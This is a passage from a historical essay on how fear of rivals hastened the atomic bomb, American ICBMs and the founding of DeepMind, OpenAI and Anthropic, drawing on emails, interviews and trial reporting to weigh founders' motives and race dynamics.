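Soviet interest in the bomb did not begin with the American project. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a chain reaction in 1934, and Ord dates the official Soviet nuclear programme to 1939. The government lowered the programme's priority after the German invasion in 1941 and revived it in 1943 with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Britain and Japan also had their own programmes by 1941. Research on fission had been published, so every major power in the war could see the possibility of a bomb.

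A programme of 50 people could not have built a bomb quickly, though. Walker finds it hard to imagine the Soviet Union making an effort on the American scale without the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima. The American bomb gave Stalin a reason to want one and proved that it would work. The American project also made the job easier, since Soviet spies had stolen much of its research. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Walker's view is a judgement that cannot be tested, but the small size of the Soviet effort before 1945 supports it.

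### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies responded with a special estimate that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. A CIA history (1975) treats this as the start of the "missile gap" controversy. In November the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Eisenhower, also claimed there was a gap.

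Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a young analyst at RAND in the late 1950s. He recalled that by the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg doubted he would live to collect a pension, so he did not join RAND's generous plan.

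The agencies disagreed widely about numbers. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) set out their 1960 forecasts for mid-1961, and later documents show how far the figures fell.

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 forecast | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 forecast | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 forecast | 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
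| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Ellsberg's later account | 4 |

The September figures, from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, count launchers, and the low end allows for a Soviet force that could fire only a token salvo. Ellsberg remembered the new estimate as exactly four missiles at one site. Belfield's timeline places that discovery in June, but the June estimate was still 50 to 100, as a State Department memorandum of early September confirms. By then the United States had about 40 operational ICBMs, a lead of ten to one on Ellsberg's count and between 1.6 and 4 to one on the official range.

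Better spying, including photographs, had finally shown the Americans how many missiles the Soviets had. A group of military intelligence officers had concluded by April 1960 that the Soviets had only one operational ICBM site, but most agencies kept predicting a large force. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories made missiles "like sausages".

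The small number also disturbed Ellsberg because the Soviets could have built many more missiles in the only years when a surprise attack might have disarmed the United States, and they had chosen not to. He concluded that he had been wrong about their aims as well as their arsenal. Yet, as with the bomb, learning that the rival was not racing did not stop the race. Belfield notes that the United States did not slow its missile programme in the early 1960s.

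Whether American missiles then caused the Soviet build-up is harder to say. Belfield writes that the Soviets decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958, but the September 1961 estimate supports a narrower claim. It judged that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while hurrying to develop a smaller successor. It predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 and judged that Moscow wanted several hundred as soon as practicable. If so, the Soviets had postponed a build-up and would have carried one out in any case. The estimate also predicted that American missiles would have a growing influence on Soviet plans. The American build-up therefore probably affected the size and pace of the Soviet one more than whether it happened, though analysts who had just been so wrong about missile numbers may have misread Soviet intentions too.

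Correcting the mistake in public was also risky. On 21 October 1961 the American official Roswell Gilpatric gave a speech showing the Soviets that Washington knew there was no missile gap. Belfield suggests that Khrushchev's government took it as a deliberate humiliation and answered with nuclear tests, including, nine days later, the largest ever. The Soviets couldn't have designed and built that bomb in nine days, so the speech can't be why they built it. But the speech may still have worsened the hostility that led to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

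### From missiles to AI

People worried about AI used to cite Szilárd as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and succeeded in reducing its risks. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced a study by Grace of whether that was true. Belfield sees the story as closer to a tragedy. He says that clever and well-meaning experts twice became convinced they were racing a totalitarian enemy, and each time their advocacy and labour sped up a weapon that the enemy was not rushing to build. He thinks this may have brought the atomic bomb forward by a decade and ICBMs by about five years.

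Belfield fears that AI researchers could do the same by persuading themselves that there is an "AGI gap", most likely with China, and backing a government sprint. Some Americans have since called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. He asks experts to confirm that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own, to distrust secrecy that shields such claims from criticism, and to remember that no sprint can succeed without their help.

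His figures of ten and five years are the weakest part of the argument. He assumes that Congress would not have funded either weapon as quickly without the fear. That is plausible, but he doesn't derive the numbers. For the bomb, he also has to assume that the powers already interested in fission would have moved slowly after the war.

One reader objected that Belfield was judging the atomic scientists with hindsight, since even a modest chance of a Nazi bomb justified a large effort. Belfield largely agrees that they were right to begin. His criticism is stronger for the later period, when better information arrived but changed little. But that information came late. Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in June 1942, and British intelligence took about eighteen months to conclude that the German project was no threat. The Americans took about three years to discover the Soviet decision of about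 1958. A government that waited for such proof before starting an AI project might wait through several generations of models. Belfield would shorten the delay by tracking computing power, government spending and top researchers who suddenly stop publishing.

Another reader pointed out that two chosen cases can't show that people usually overestimate their rivals. The United States once made the opposite mistake, expecting the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield accepted the point and said he had meant to tell a cautionary tale. He also has other examples. In the mid-1950s, American estimates put the number of Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had 30 of the type in question in 1956 and built only 93 in total. After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969,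 Soviet leaders assumed he was cheating, which is partly why they ran the largest such programme in history.

AI also differs from both weapons in who pays for it. Governments bought the bombs and missiles, and they would have had much less reason to without an enemy to fear. Belfield imagined an AI sprint costing 0.4 per cent of American national income, or about $84 billion a year. By 2025 four technology companies were already spending more than three times that on AI infrastructure, both to serve customers and to beat rivals. Proof that China was not racing would remove one argument for a government project, but companies would still have a reason to build AI for their customers.

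## DeepMind, 2010: a laboratory that grew out of talk about superintelligence

DeepMind had no customers and no enemy when Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. But Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer who led the company until 2026, called it the new Manhattan Project. He told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that this made the location of its first office perfect, because it was beside the pedestrian crossing where Szilárd had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Mallaby repeats the remark in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*.

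DeepMind's founders believed that AGI was possible within a few decades, which few scientists or investors then thought. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on critics such as Suleyman, who later fell out with him. The story of the early years therefore depends heavily on the memories of people who later succeeded.

### Where the founders got the idea

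Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his expectations about when AGI would arrive in about 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to exploit this growth would become increasingly valuable, so people would look hard for them and probably find them. He also calculated that computers in the 2020s would be able to learn from more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. In 2011 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his forecast. His reasoning implied that cheap computing and ordinary incentives would lead to AGI whether or not anyone had read Kurzweil.

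Legg's technical ideas came from universities. His doctoral thesis at the Università della Svizzera italiana, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), studied AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ so that simpler explanations count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI in full, but by 2009 a cut-down version could learn noughts and crosses and a simple form of Pac-Man without being told the rules.

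Yudkowsky's influence on Legg is harder to trace. As a teenager in the late 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, because he assumed that a mind much wiser than ours would also be good. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, to build a superintelligence. Within a few years he decided that it could just as easily have terrible goals, and he turned to "Friendly AI", the problem of making such a machine safe. Legg argued with him in blog comments about, among other things, whether a superintelligence would need to think about God, since only another superintelligence could stop it.

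*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes the bleak forecast Legg gave at the end of a London talk on Halloween 2009. He predicted that by the early 2020s many groups would be building AGI modelled on the brain, and the promising ones would get access to the biggest supercomputers, but nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI. Within about a year, he had helped to start one of these groups, DeepMind.

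Legg's 2011 interview suggests why he was willing to. He called AI his number one risk for the century and put the chance that badly made AI would soon lead to human extinction at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". But he doubted that anyone could make AGI safe before understanding how it would work, and someone who thinks this can see building AI as a necessary part of making it safe. He also worried about warnings, saying that by the time mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

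Without Yudkowsky, Legg would probably still have expected AGI in the 2020s. He says he was worried about its safety long before DeepMind. He did clearly get contacts from Yudkowsky's circle.

Hassabis's ambition was older still. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Hassabis had been determined to build superintelligence since he was about 17. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had convinced him that a big enough computer could do whatever a brain does. He then turned down an offer of more than a million dollars in today's money to stay at a games studio, and studied computer science at Cambridge instead. *Book Review*, a post about Mallaby's book on the Millicosm blog, dates Hassabis's plan to build AGI much later, to the end of his doctorate in neuroscience. Both accounts could be right if he had the ambition first and made the plan later.

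So Hassabis would almost certainly have worked on AI even if he had never met Yudkowsky. This weakens the claim that Yudkowsky caused DeepMind's founding, but it does less to weaken the claim that belief in powerful AI did, because Hassabis and Legg had each got that belief from a popular book when AI could do very little.

### An introduction in San Francisco

Hassabis had looked for money in London in the late 1990s, when he was starting a games company. A venture capitalist gave him lunch and far too much to drink, then offered him a job as a currency trader. In 2010 he tried California instead, and Legg took him to the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute, where they hoped to find an investor.

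According to the Millicosm review, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder turned venture capitalist. Hassabis talked to Thiel, a keen chess player, about the balance between the bishop and the knight and didn't mention his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis made his pitch.

Hassabis could probably have met Thiel without an introduction, since both were at the Summit and Hassabis was good at getting people's attention. But he had never belonged to the crowd that talked about the singularity, so he might not have gone without Legg, and without the Summit he would have had no obvious way to reach an investor who already took superintelligence seriously. Thiel had even funded Yudkowsky, as Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* recalls, though Thiel has since named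 him as the type of "Luddite" who wants to stop all science.

### Two million dollars

Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, paid $2 million for half of DeepMind. Mallaby says Hassabis had "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. In 2010, AI could not reliably recognise a photograph of a cat. Legg remembers AGI as a "fringe term".

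Thiel was interested but kept his distance. His partner Luke Nosek, who had backed SpaceX early and was looking for another Elon Musk, was enthusiastic. The other partners disliked the idea of a company in London, so Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings. Founders Fund, unusually, let individual partners act on their own conviction, because Thiel thought that if they voted on investments, they would end up with companies nobody objected to. A vote might well have gone against DeepMind. This is the selection effect of the unilateralist's curse again, although here the aim was profit and the rule was deliberate.

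If Nosek and Thiel had said no, Hassabis might have found another believer or gone to a university. Mallaby says Hassabis would happily have built AGI at a university if that had been possible. Progress there would probably have been slower. Legg says DeepMind could take on bigger projects with bigger teams than small academic groups could.

Believers did not provide all of DeepMind's money, even early on. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, reports that by late 2012 Thiel had given up on investing further because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. This is slightly too strong if it means that his firm stopped investing, since Mallaby told Ferriss that Founders Fund put money into the third funding round, though it pulled out of leading the round at the last minute.

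It is easy to believe that DeepMind was too expensive. The cheques were getting bigger, and the other partners wanted to know what the product would be. Hassabis thought this question was absurd because he expected the technology to change every product.

"Too mainstream" is odder, and the LessWrong reviewer calls it bizarre. It makes some sense if it refers to DeepMind's methods. In autumn 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs, and companies began competing to hire people who understood such networks. A contrarian investor could reasonably have thought the field was getting crowded. But those companies wanted image recognition, and DeepMind was selling AGI. If AGI had been mainstream, other investors would have replaced Thiel easily, and believers would have brought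 DeepMind forward by only perhaps two years. Instead, Hassabis was spending about half his time looking for money in California, and he hated it. Belief in AGI was still scarce after 2012, and the people who held it could no longer afford to fund DeepMind.

### The sale to Google

Two of the other early investors are well known for fearing AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, has given heavily to research on AI risk. Musk said in a 2014 television interview that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on a technology that might be dangerous, not to make money. A forum post, *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, lists both investments and raises the question of what would have happened without them. Musk's stake was small, so DeepMind could probably have managed without it. Still, a company can use a worried investor's money to build AI as easily as anyone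 else's, and in those years few investors without such worries were available as replacements.

Musk's interest mattered more than his money. He and Hassabis met because Thiel had funded them both. Musk said that his rockets were the most important project in the world, because people could go to Mars if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too. Mallaby, who tells this story, attributes Musk's later attempt to buy DeepMind mainly to a desire to win. He also gives the nobler explanation, that Musk wanted to safeguard DeepMind for humanity, but qualifies it with "allegedly".

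Musk also boasted about his investment to Larry Page, a founder of Google, and both reviews of the book suggest that this helped prompt Google's bid. If so, Musk, who had invested because he feared AI, helped one of the world's richest companies acquire the laboratory. Google might have bid anyway, since Page's father had been an early AI researcher and, after AlexNet, the company had commercial reasons to buy talent.

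Facebook offered more money than Google. Over dinner, Hassabis tested its head, Mark Zuckerberg, by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing, and found him just as excited about those as about AI. Hassabis turned down Musk because Musk had no serious computing power. Google could promise plenty of it, and bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million, or about $650 million.

Mallaby estimates that Google then spent almost $1 billion a year on DeepMind's research for a decade. That averages more per day than Founders Fund's first investment in DeepMind. By then the money came from a company that made most of its revenue from advertising, though some of the interest still came from belief in AGI. Hassabis chose Google partly because it could supply computers and partly because he thought the buyer should understand what AGI meant.

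### How much sooner?

AlexNet is the best evidence that AI would have advanced without DeepMind. The Toronto group did not need Thiel's money, and its result drew investment into the whole field. Hinton's motive also had little to do with beating anyone to AGI. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he did the research despite his fears about how governments would use it, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." Rotblat had heard much the same reason from his colleagues at Los Alamos.

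DeepMind specialized in combining neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In December 2013 it showed a program that had taught itself to play Atari games. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. DeepMind staged the match, held in South Korea with a $1 million prize, to get as much media attention as it could. Legg says AlphaGo changed some people's minds about AI. This is a clear case of progress in AI convincing people who could then fund more of it.

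But today's chatbots are based largely on other work. Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use. Around 2019, DeepMind underestimated how much language models would improve by getting bigger, and it fell behind for a while. Without DeepMind, reinforcement learning might have matured later, but language models could still have advanced by several other routes.

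When Patel asked Legg about this, he said that DeepMind had perhaps "sped things up a bit" and that most of its advances would have happened before long, because other people are often close to the same good ideas. Legg has a reason to play down the effect, since he worries about the dangers of AI, but as a founder he also has a reason to exaggerate it. His examples support a small speedup better than a large one. He was less sure whether DeepMind had helped safety more than capabilities. He said it had always had an AGI safety group, but he also recalled that its first safety researcher joined in about 2013 and agreed to work on safety only part-time, for fear of hurting his career.

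Credit for speeding up AI shrinks quickly with each step back along a chain like this one, because the next step might have happened anyway. Suppose that DeepMind brought the whole field forward by 12 months, and that without money from believers there was a 70 per cent chance it would never have started. The believers' money then brought the field forward by an expected 0.7 × 12, or 8.4 months. Suppose also that Hassabis had a 50 per cent chance of finding such money without Yudkowsky's introduction. The introduction's expected effect was then half as large, 4.2 months. If his chance was 80 per cent, the effect was less than two months. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Yudkowsky could have made little personal difference even if DeepMind depended on a community of people who believed in superintelligence.

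The calculation leaves out DeepMind's effect on its rivals. Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would build AGI together in one careful team, with nobody to race against. As part of the sale, he bargained for a committee to oversee the safety and ethics of DeepMind's work, and he invited Musk to join it, partly to soothe Musk's feelings about losing to Google. Musk heard DeepMind's plans when the committee met at SpaceX in 2015, and by the end of that year he was co-chair of OpenAI, a rival lab.

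## OpenAI and Anthropic: laboratories founded for fear of what others would build

Altman proposed the laboratory that became OpenAI in an email to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. He wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested that Y Combinator might start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could get many of the 50 or so best researchers, pay them as a start-up would, and have a non-profit hold the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

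### Altman's argument

The argument begins with the claim that nobody can stop AI. That may be true in the long run, but governments might still be able to delay AI for decades, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to start a laboratory. Earlier that year, Altman had written as though governments could do quite a lot about AI. In *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, he wanted companies to show regulators their progress periodically and suggested confining advanced development to computers with no network connection. He thought superhuman AI was probably decades away and that American companies would not lose their lead because of a little regulation. By June he had put the laboratory ahead of regulation. He told Musk he would hold back a planned letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it.

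Altman's email didn't explain why Google would be a bad builder of AI, but Musk hardly needed an explanation. He had tried to buy DeepMind before Google did, and he has often described an argument in which Larry Page accused him of prejudice in favour of his own species. Mallaby told Persuasion that the early talks between Musk and Altman were about being safer than DeepMind, "like a competitive safety thing". But Altman was comparing Google's existing researchers with a team he had not yet hired, so he could imagine that team being as careful as he liked.

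He also assumed that the new laboratory could be first. If it came second, Google would still build the first AGI, and would rush more to do it. In the earlier invented example, a newcomer expected a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe if it stayed out, 15 per cent if it entered and won, and 35 per cent if it entered and lost. If q is its chance of winning, entering leads to a risk of 15q + 35(1 − q) per cent, which is below 30 only if q is above a quarter. Altman may not have thought his chances were that good. He later recalled that AGI had been "a pipe dream" and that DeepMind had "seemed impossibly far ahead", according to Barchart's *We got very close to not starting OpenAI*.

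Musk and Altman both had other ways to act on their fears. Musk had a place on DeepMind's oversight committee and had just paid for safety research, and Altman could have pressed for the regulation he had proposed. Altman's email shows that he had thought about stopping AI and given up on the idea, but not that he had compared a new laboratory with these alternatives.

### Bostrom, Puerto Rico and Yudkowsky

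Altman and Musk had both read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a dense work of philosophy that became a best-seller (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker, 2015). Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that its goals could be fatal to humanity unless its makers solve some very hard problems beforehand. Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic. He came away from this debate fearing that a machine might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal. He also thought that what happened with the first superintelligent machine would be very important, a belief that gives anyone who holds it a motive to choose who builds that machine.

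Discussion of smarter-than-human AI was spreading quickly. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) recalled that long-term questions about it were absent from mainstream discussion when Bostrom's book came out. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people who feared AI. Musk attended, and soon afterwards he gave $10 million for safety research.

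Yudkowsky, apparently recalling this meeting, told the Bankless podcast in 2023 that he had hoped powerful people were finally noticing the danger. He said the meeting led instead to OpenAI, which he considered close to the worst possible response. He thinks Musk chose openness so that friends would stop calling him a Luddite. His account overstates the link between the conference and OpenAI, since Altman wrote to Musk more than four months later and didn't mention the conference. But the conference probably helped turn Musk's worry into a project.

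Openness was the founders' main public answer to Bostrom. In an interview quoted by Slate Star Codex, Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman said he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence but to be open source. In January 2016 somebody sent Musk the blog's post criticizing them, and he forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that it would make sense to share less as AGI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". Three weeks after the launch, the founders privately regarded openness as temporary and partly as a way to hire people.

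On 3 February 2023, Altman gave Yudkowsky some of the credit for OpenAI. In the same post as the remark about accelerating AGI, he wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the full post.

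Altman knows his own reasons best, but he was writing eight years later about a man who had been attacking his company, and the compliment also works as a jab. Yudkowsky had said two months earlier that, as far as he could remember, they had never met, so his influence must have come mainly through his writing and other people. One route was Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, whom Altman thanked in his 2015 posts for reading drafts. In those posts Altman praised Bostrom's book by name but didn't mention Yudkowsky.

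Altman has also said that he and his colleagues came "very close to not starting OpenAI". If so, the absence of any one of several influences might have stopped them. These influences could include Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk's money and Google's purchase of DeepMind.

Yudkowsky has never welcomed the credit. In a post discussed in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a forum debate, he wrote that the launch did so much harm that nothing else the people involved had done in their lives mattered by comparison. He blamed them for wrecking a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among the people working on AGI. Markowitz reports in *Will AI save us or destroy us?* that Yudkowsky says he realised on the day OpenAI launched that humanity probably wouldn't survive.

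Several people in the forum debate doubted that the cooperation would have lasted, because DeepMind already belonged to one of the world's largest companies and other companies had strong reasons to copy it. A defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that more laboratories would probably have appeared eventually, but that OpenAI sped this up. This claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's and much easier to support.

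### Running from DeepMind

The competition for staff started before OpenAI announced itself. On the morning of the launch, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers. He proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding researchers each got another $100,000 the next day.

In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind probably had a more than 10 per cent chance of creating a "deep mind" within two or three years, though perhaps not more than 50. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". OpenAI (2024) published the message in a post answering his lawsuit. Sutskever replied the same day that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing, and that the field was "doing pretty badly with language". Two days later Greg Brockman, another co-founder,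 asked Musk how much to offer recruits, and Musk told him to offer more. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

DeepMind was a real rival that planned to build AGI, which makes this race different from the one with Germany. If Musk made a mistake, it was about how close DeepMind was. His rule about competitors is more worrying than his estimate. A company that overestimates one rival may only waste money, but if every company follows his rule, each will hurry because it sees the others hurrying.

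Donors paid for OpenAI's early work. Musk wanted it to announce a $1 billion commitment because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026).

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI another $30 million. The foundation had grown out of GiveWell, which had called Bostrom's book the most detailed argument for a particular risk from AI, without endorsing all of it. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over safety, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Alexander Berger, who later ran the foundation with Karnofsky, has acknowledged the argument that alarm about AI helped create DeepMind and OpenAI, without saying it was right.

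The grant could not have created OpenAI, which was already more than a year old, but it was almost as large as Musk's contribution. Karnofsky also seems to have tried to use his influence. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk, passed on Altman's report that Karnofsky disliked a plan to turn OpenAI into a business and might give more money if it stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million.

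By then the founders thought they needed far more. In July 2017 Sutskever asked to expand as soon as possible from 600 to 5,000 of the chips used to train neural networks, and estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. That month Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions, writing that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work and that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed. He planned to form a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project at a later date, which he wrote as two question marks.

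On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota. Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step and called the victory "the triggering event". The following April, Zilis told him that the program's rapid improvement had made people inside OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. These messages are evidence of the feedback loop. The founders had funded the program because they expected powerful AI, and its success strengthened that expectation and made them want more money.

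### The "AGI dictatorship"

The negotiations about the new company broke down over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive, at least at first. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He reminded them that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one. They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

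They also told Altman they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying.

The letter is good evidence that the founders meant what they said about powerful AI, because they argued privately about who would control a machine that did not exist and lost their largest donor over it. But it also shows that people who fear a rival dictator can still want control themselves, and that a founder can worry about humanity and about shares at the same time.

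In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company, Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI was burning money and could not seriously compete with Google. He wrote that OpenAI might be making things worse if it continued to publish openly, because Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. Karpathy was raising one of the critics' objections to OpenAI within about two years of its founding. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using car sales to fund a bigger effort.

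Musk left the board that February. In December he told the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. OpenAI wrote in its draft announcement that it had needed to grow much faster than planned because spending on computing power across the field was rising exponentially. It also promised to merge with another organisation that shared its values if necessary to avoid a competitive race, though nobody has yet used that clause to end one.

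### What the trial added

Musk sued, accusing Altman and others of betraying a promise to keep OpenAI a charity, and the case reached trial in Oakland in April 2026. Ortutay reports that Musk testified he was enthusiastic at first, then lost confidence, and by late 2022 feared Altman was trying to "steal the charity". OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had wanted control for himself and was suing to help xAI, the competitor he launched in 2023. They also argued that OpenAI had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

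The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, because he had filed them too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original purpose, so the verdict does not settle why its founders started it. Musk said he would appeal.

The testimony is less reliable because each side needed a particular story about motive. Musk had to show that the founders shared a charitable purpose and that Altman later betrayed it. OpenAI's position was stronger if Musk had wanted power and the race had left the company no choice. Neither side had much reason to tell the jury that everyone's motives were mixed.

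The old emails are better evidence than the trial testimony, since they weren't written for a jury. But each side had reasons to publicise the messages that suited it, sometimes with passages blacked out, and people had written the emails to persuade one another. In May 2015 Altman was seeking support from Elon Musk, who was rich and had lost DeepMind to Google, so he had good reason to bring up Google whatever he thought of it himself.

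One exhibit, an email quoted in Willison (2026), raises a different doubt about motive. On 1 October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board about a step he thought would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A founder who feared a reckless race would want fewer new competitors, but so would any company with a lead to protect, so the email is consistent with either motive.

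### Anthropic

In his 2015 posts, Altman especially thanks Dario Amodei for reading his drafts. Amodei joined OpenAI the next year and went on to lead research there, including work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that showed how much such systems improve with size. At the end of 2020 he left with several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. He has since explained that the group believed that models would keep getting better with more computing power and that making them bigger would not by itself make them safe. They did not trust OpenAI's leaders to act on the second belief and preferred to pursue their own vision elsewhere.

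Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the founders believed that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident it would go well. They admitted that nearly everyone who had made such a claim about their own work had been wrong. They also expected AI to speed up AI research, and pointed to programming models that were already making researchers more productive. They thought safety researchers needed access to the most capable models because some dangers might appear only in those models.

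In a later statement, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Altman made the same argument in 2015, but OpenAI is now one of the developers to get ahead of. A Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, quotes Anthropic's passage and asks what is safe about working with the Pentagon.

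The argument that others would build powerful AI anyway had a firmer basis by 2021. In 2015, hardly anyone was trying to build AGI, and OpenAI's founders were guessing that others would. Six years later, several rich companies were training large language models and investors could see the results. Anthropic's founders were right that powerful AI was coming whether or not they started a company, but it was coming partly because of their earlier work building GPT-3.

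Anthropic had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the spring of 2022, but used it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic probably gave up a large commercial lead by waiting, which makes the decision better evidence of sincerity than any statement of values. The decision also shows how little one company's restraint could achieve. If Claude would otherwise have set off the boom in chatbots, Anthropic delayed the boom by only some months, until a competitor started it.

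Some people had expected the restraint to last. Moskovitz, an early investor, and at least one other person got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only its second-best ones, waiting for others to move first so that it didn't drive the race. In 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which critics regard as a breach of that policy because Anthropic presented the model as an advance on the frontier. These accounts are recollections of private conversations, and they describe an impression, which is weaker evidence of a commitment than a promise would be. Still, a laboratory that needs customers and investors will find it hard to withhold its best product, and the founders could have foreseen that.

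The harshest critics on the Effective Altruism Forum call Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists. They say the same researchers hastened AI twice, first by scaling up GPT at OpenAI in the name of safety, then by starting a competitor, and that no safety work could make up for the time lost. The claim that they hastened AI is better supported, since GPT-3 gave other companies a method that worked and a reason to copy it. To show that safety work couldn't make up for this, critics would have to measure both the months lost and the value of the research, which nobody has done.

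In *Anthropic*, Matuschak finds that the company's case does not discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of which favour going faster, or how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. The second omission matters especially here, because the whole bet depends on how other laboratories behave.

### The defence

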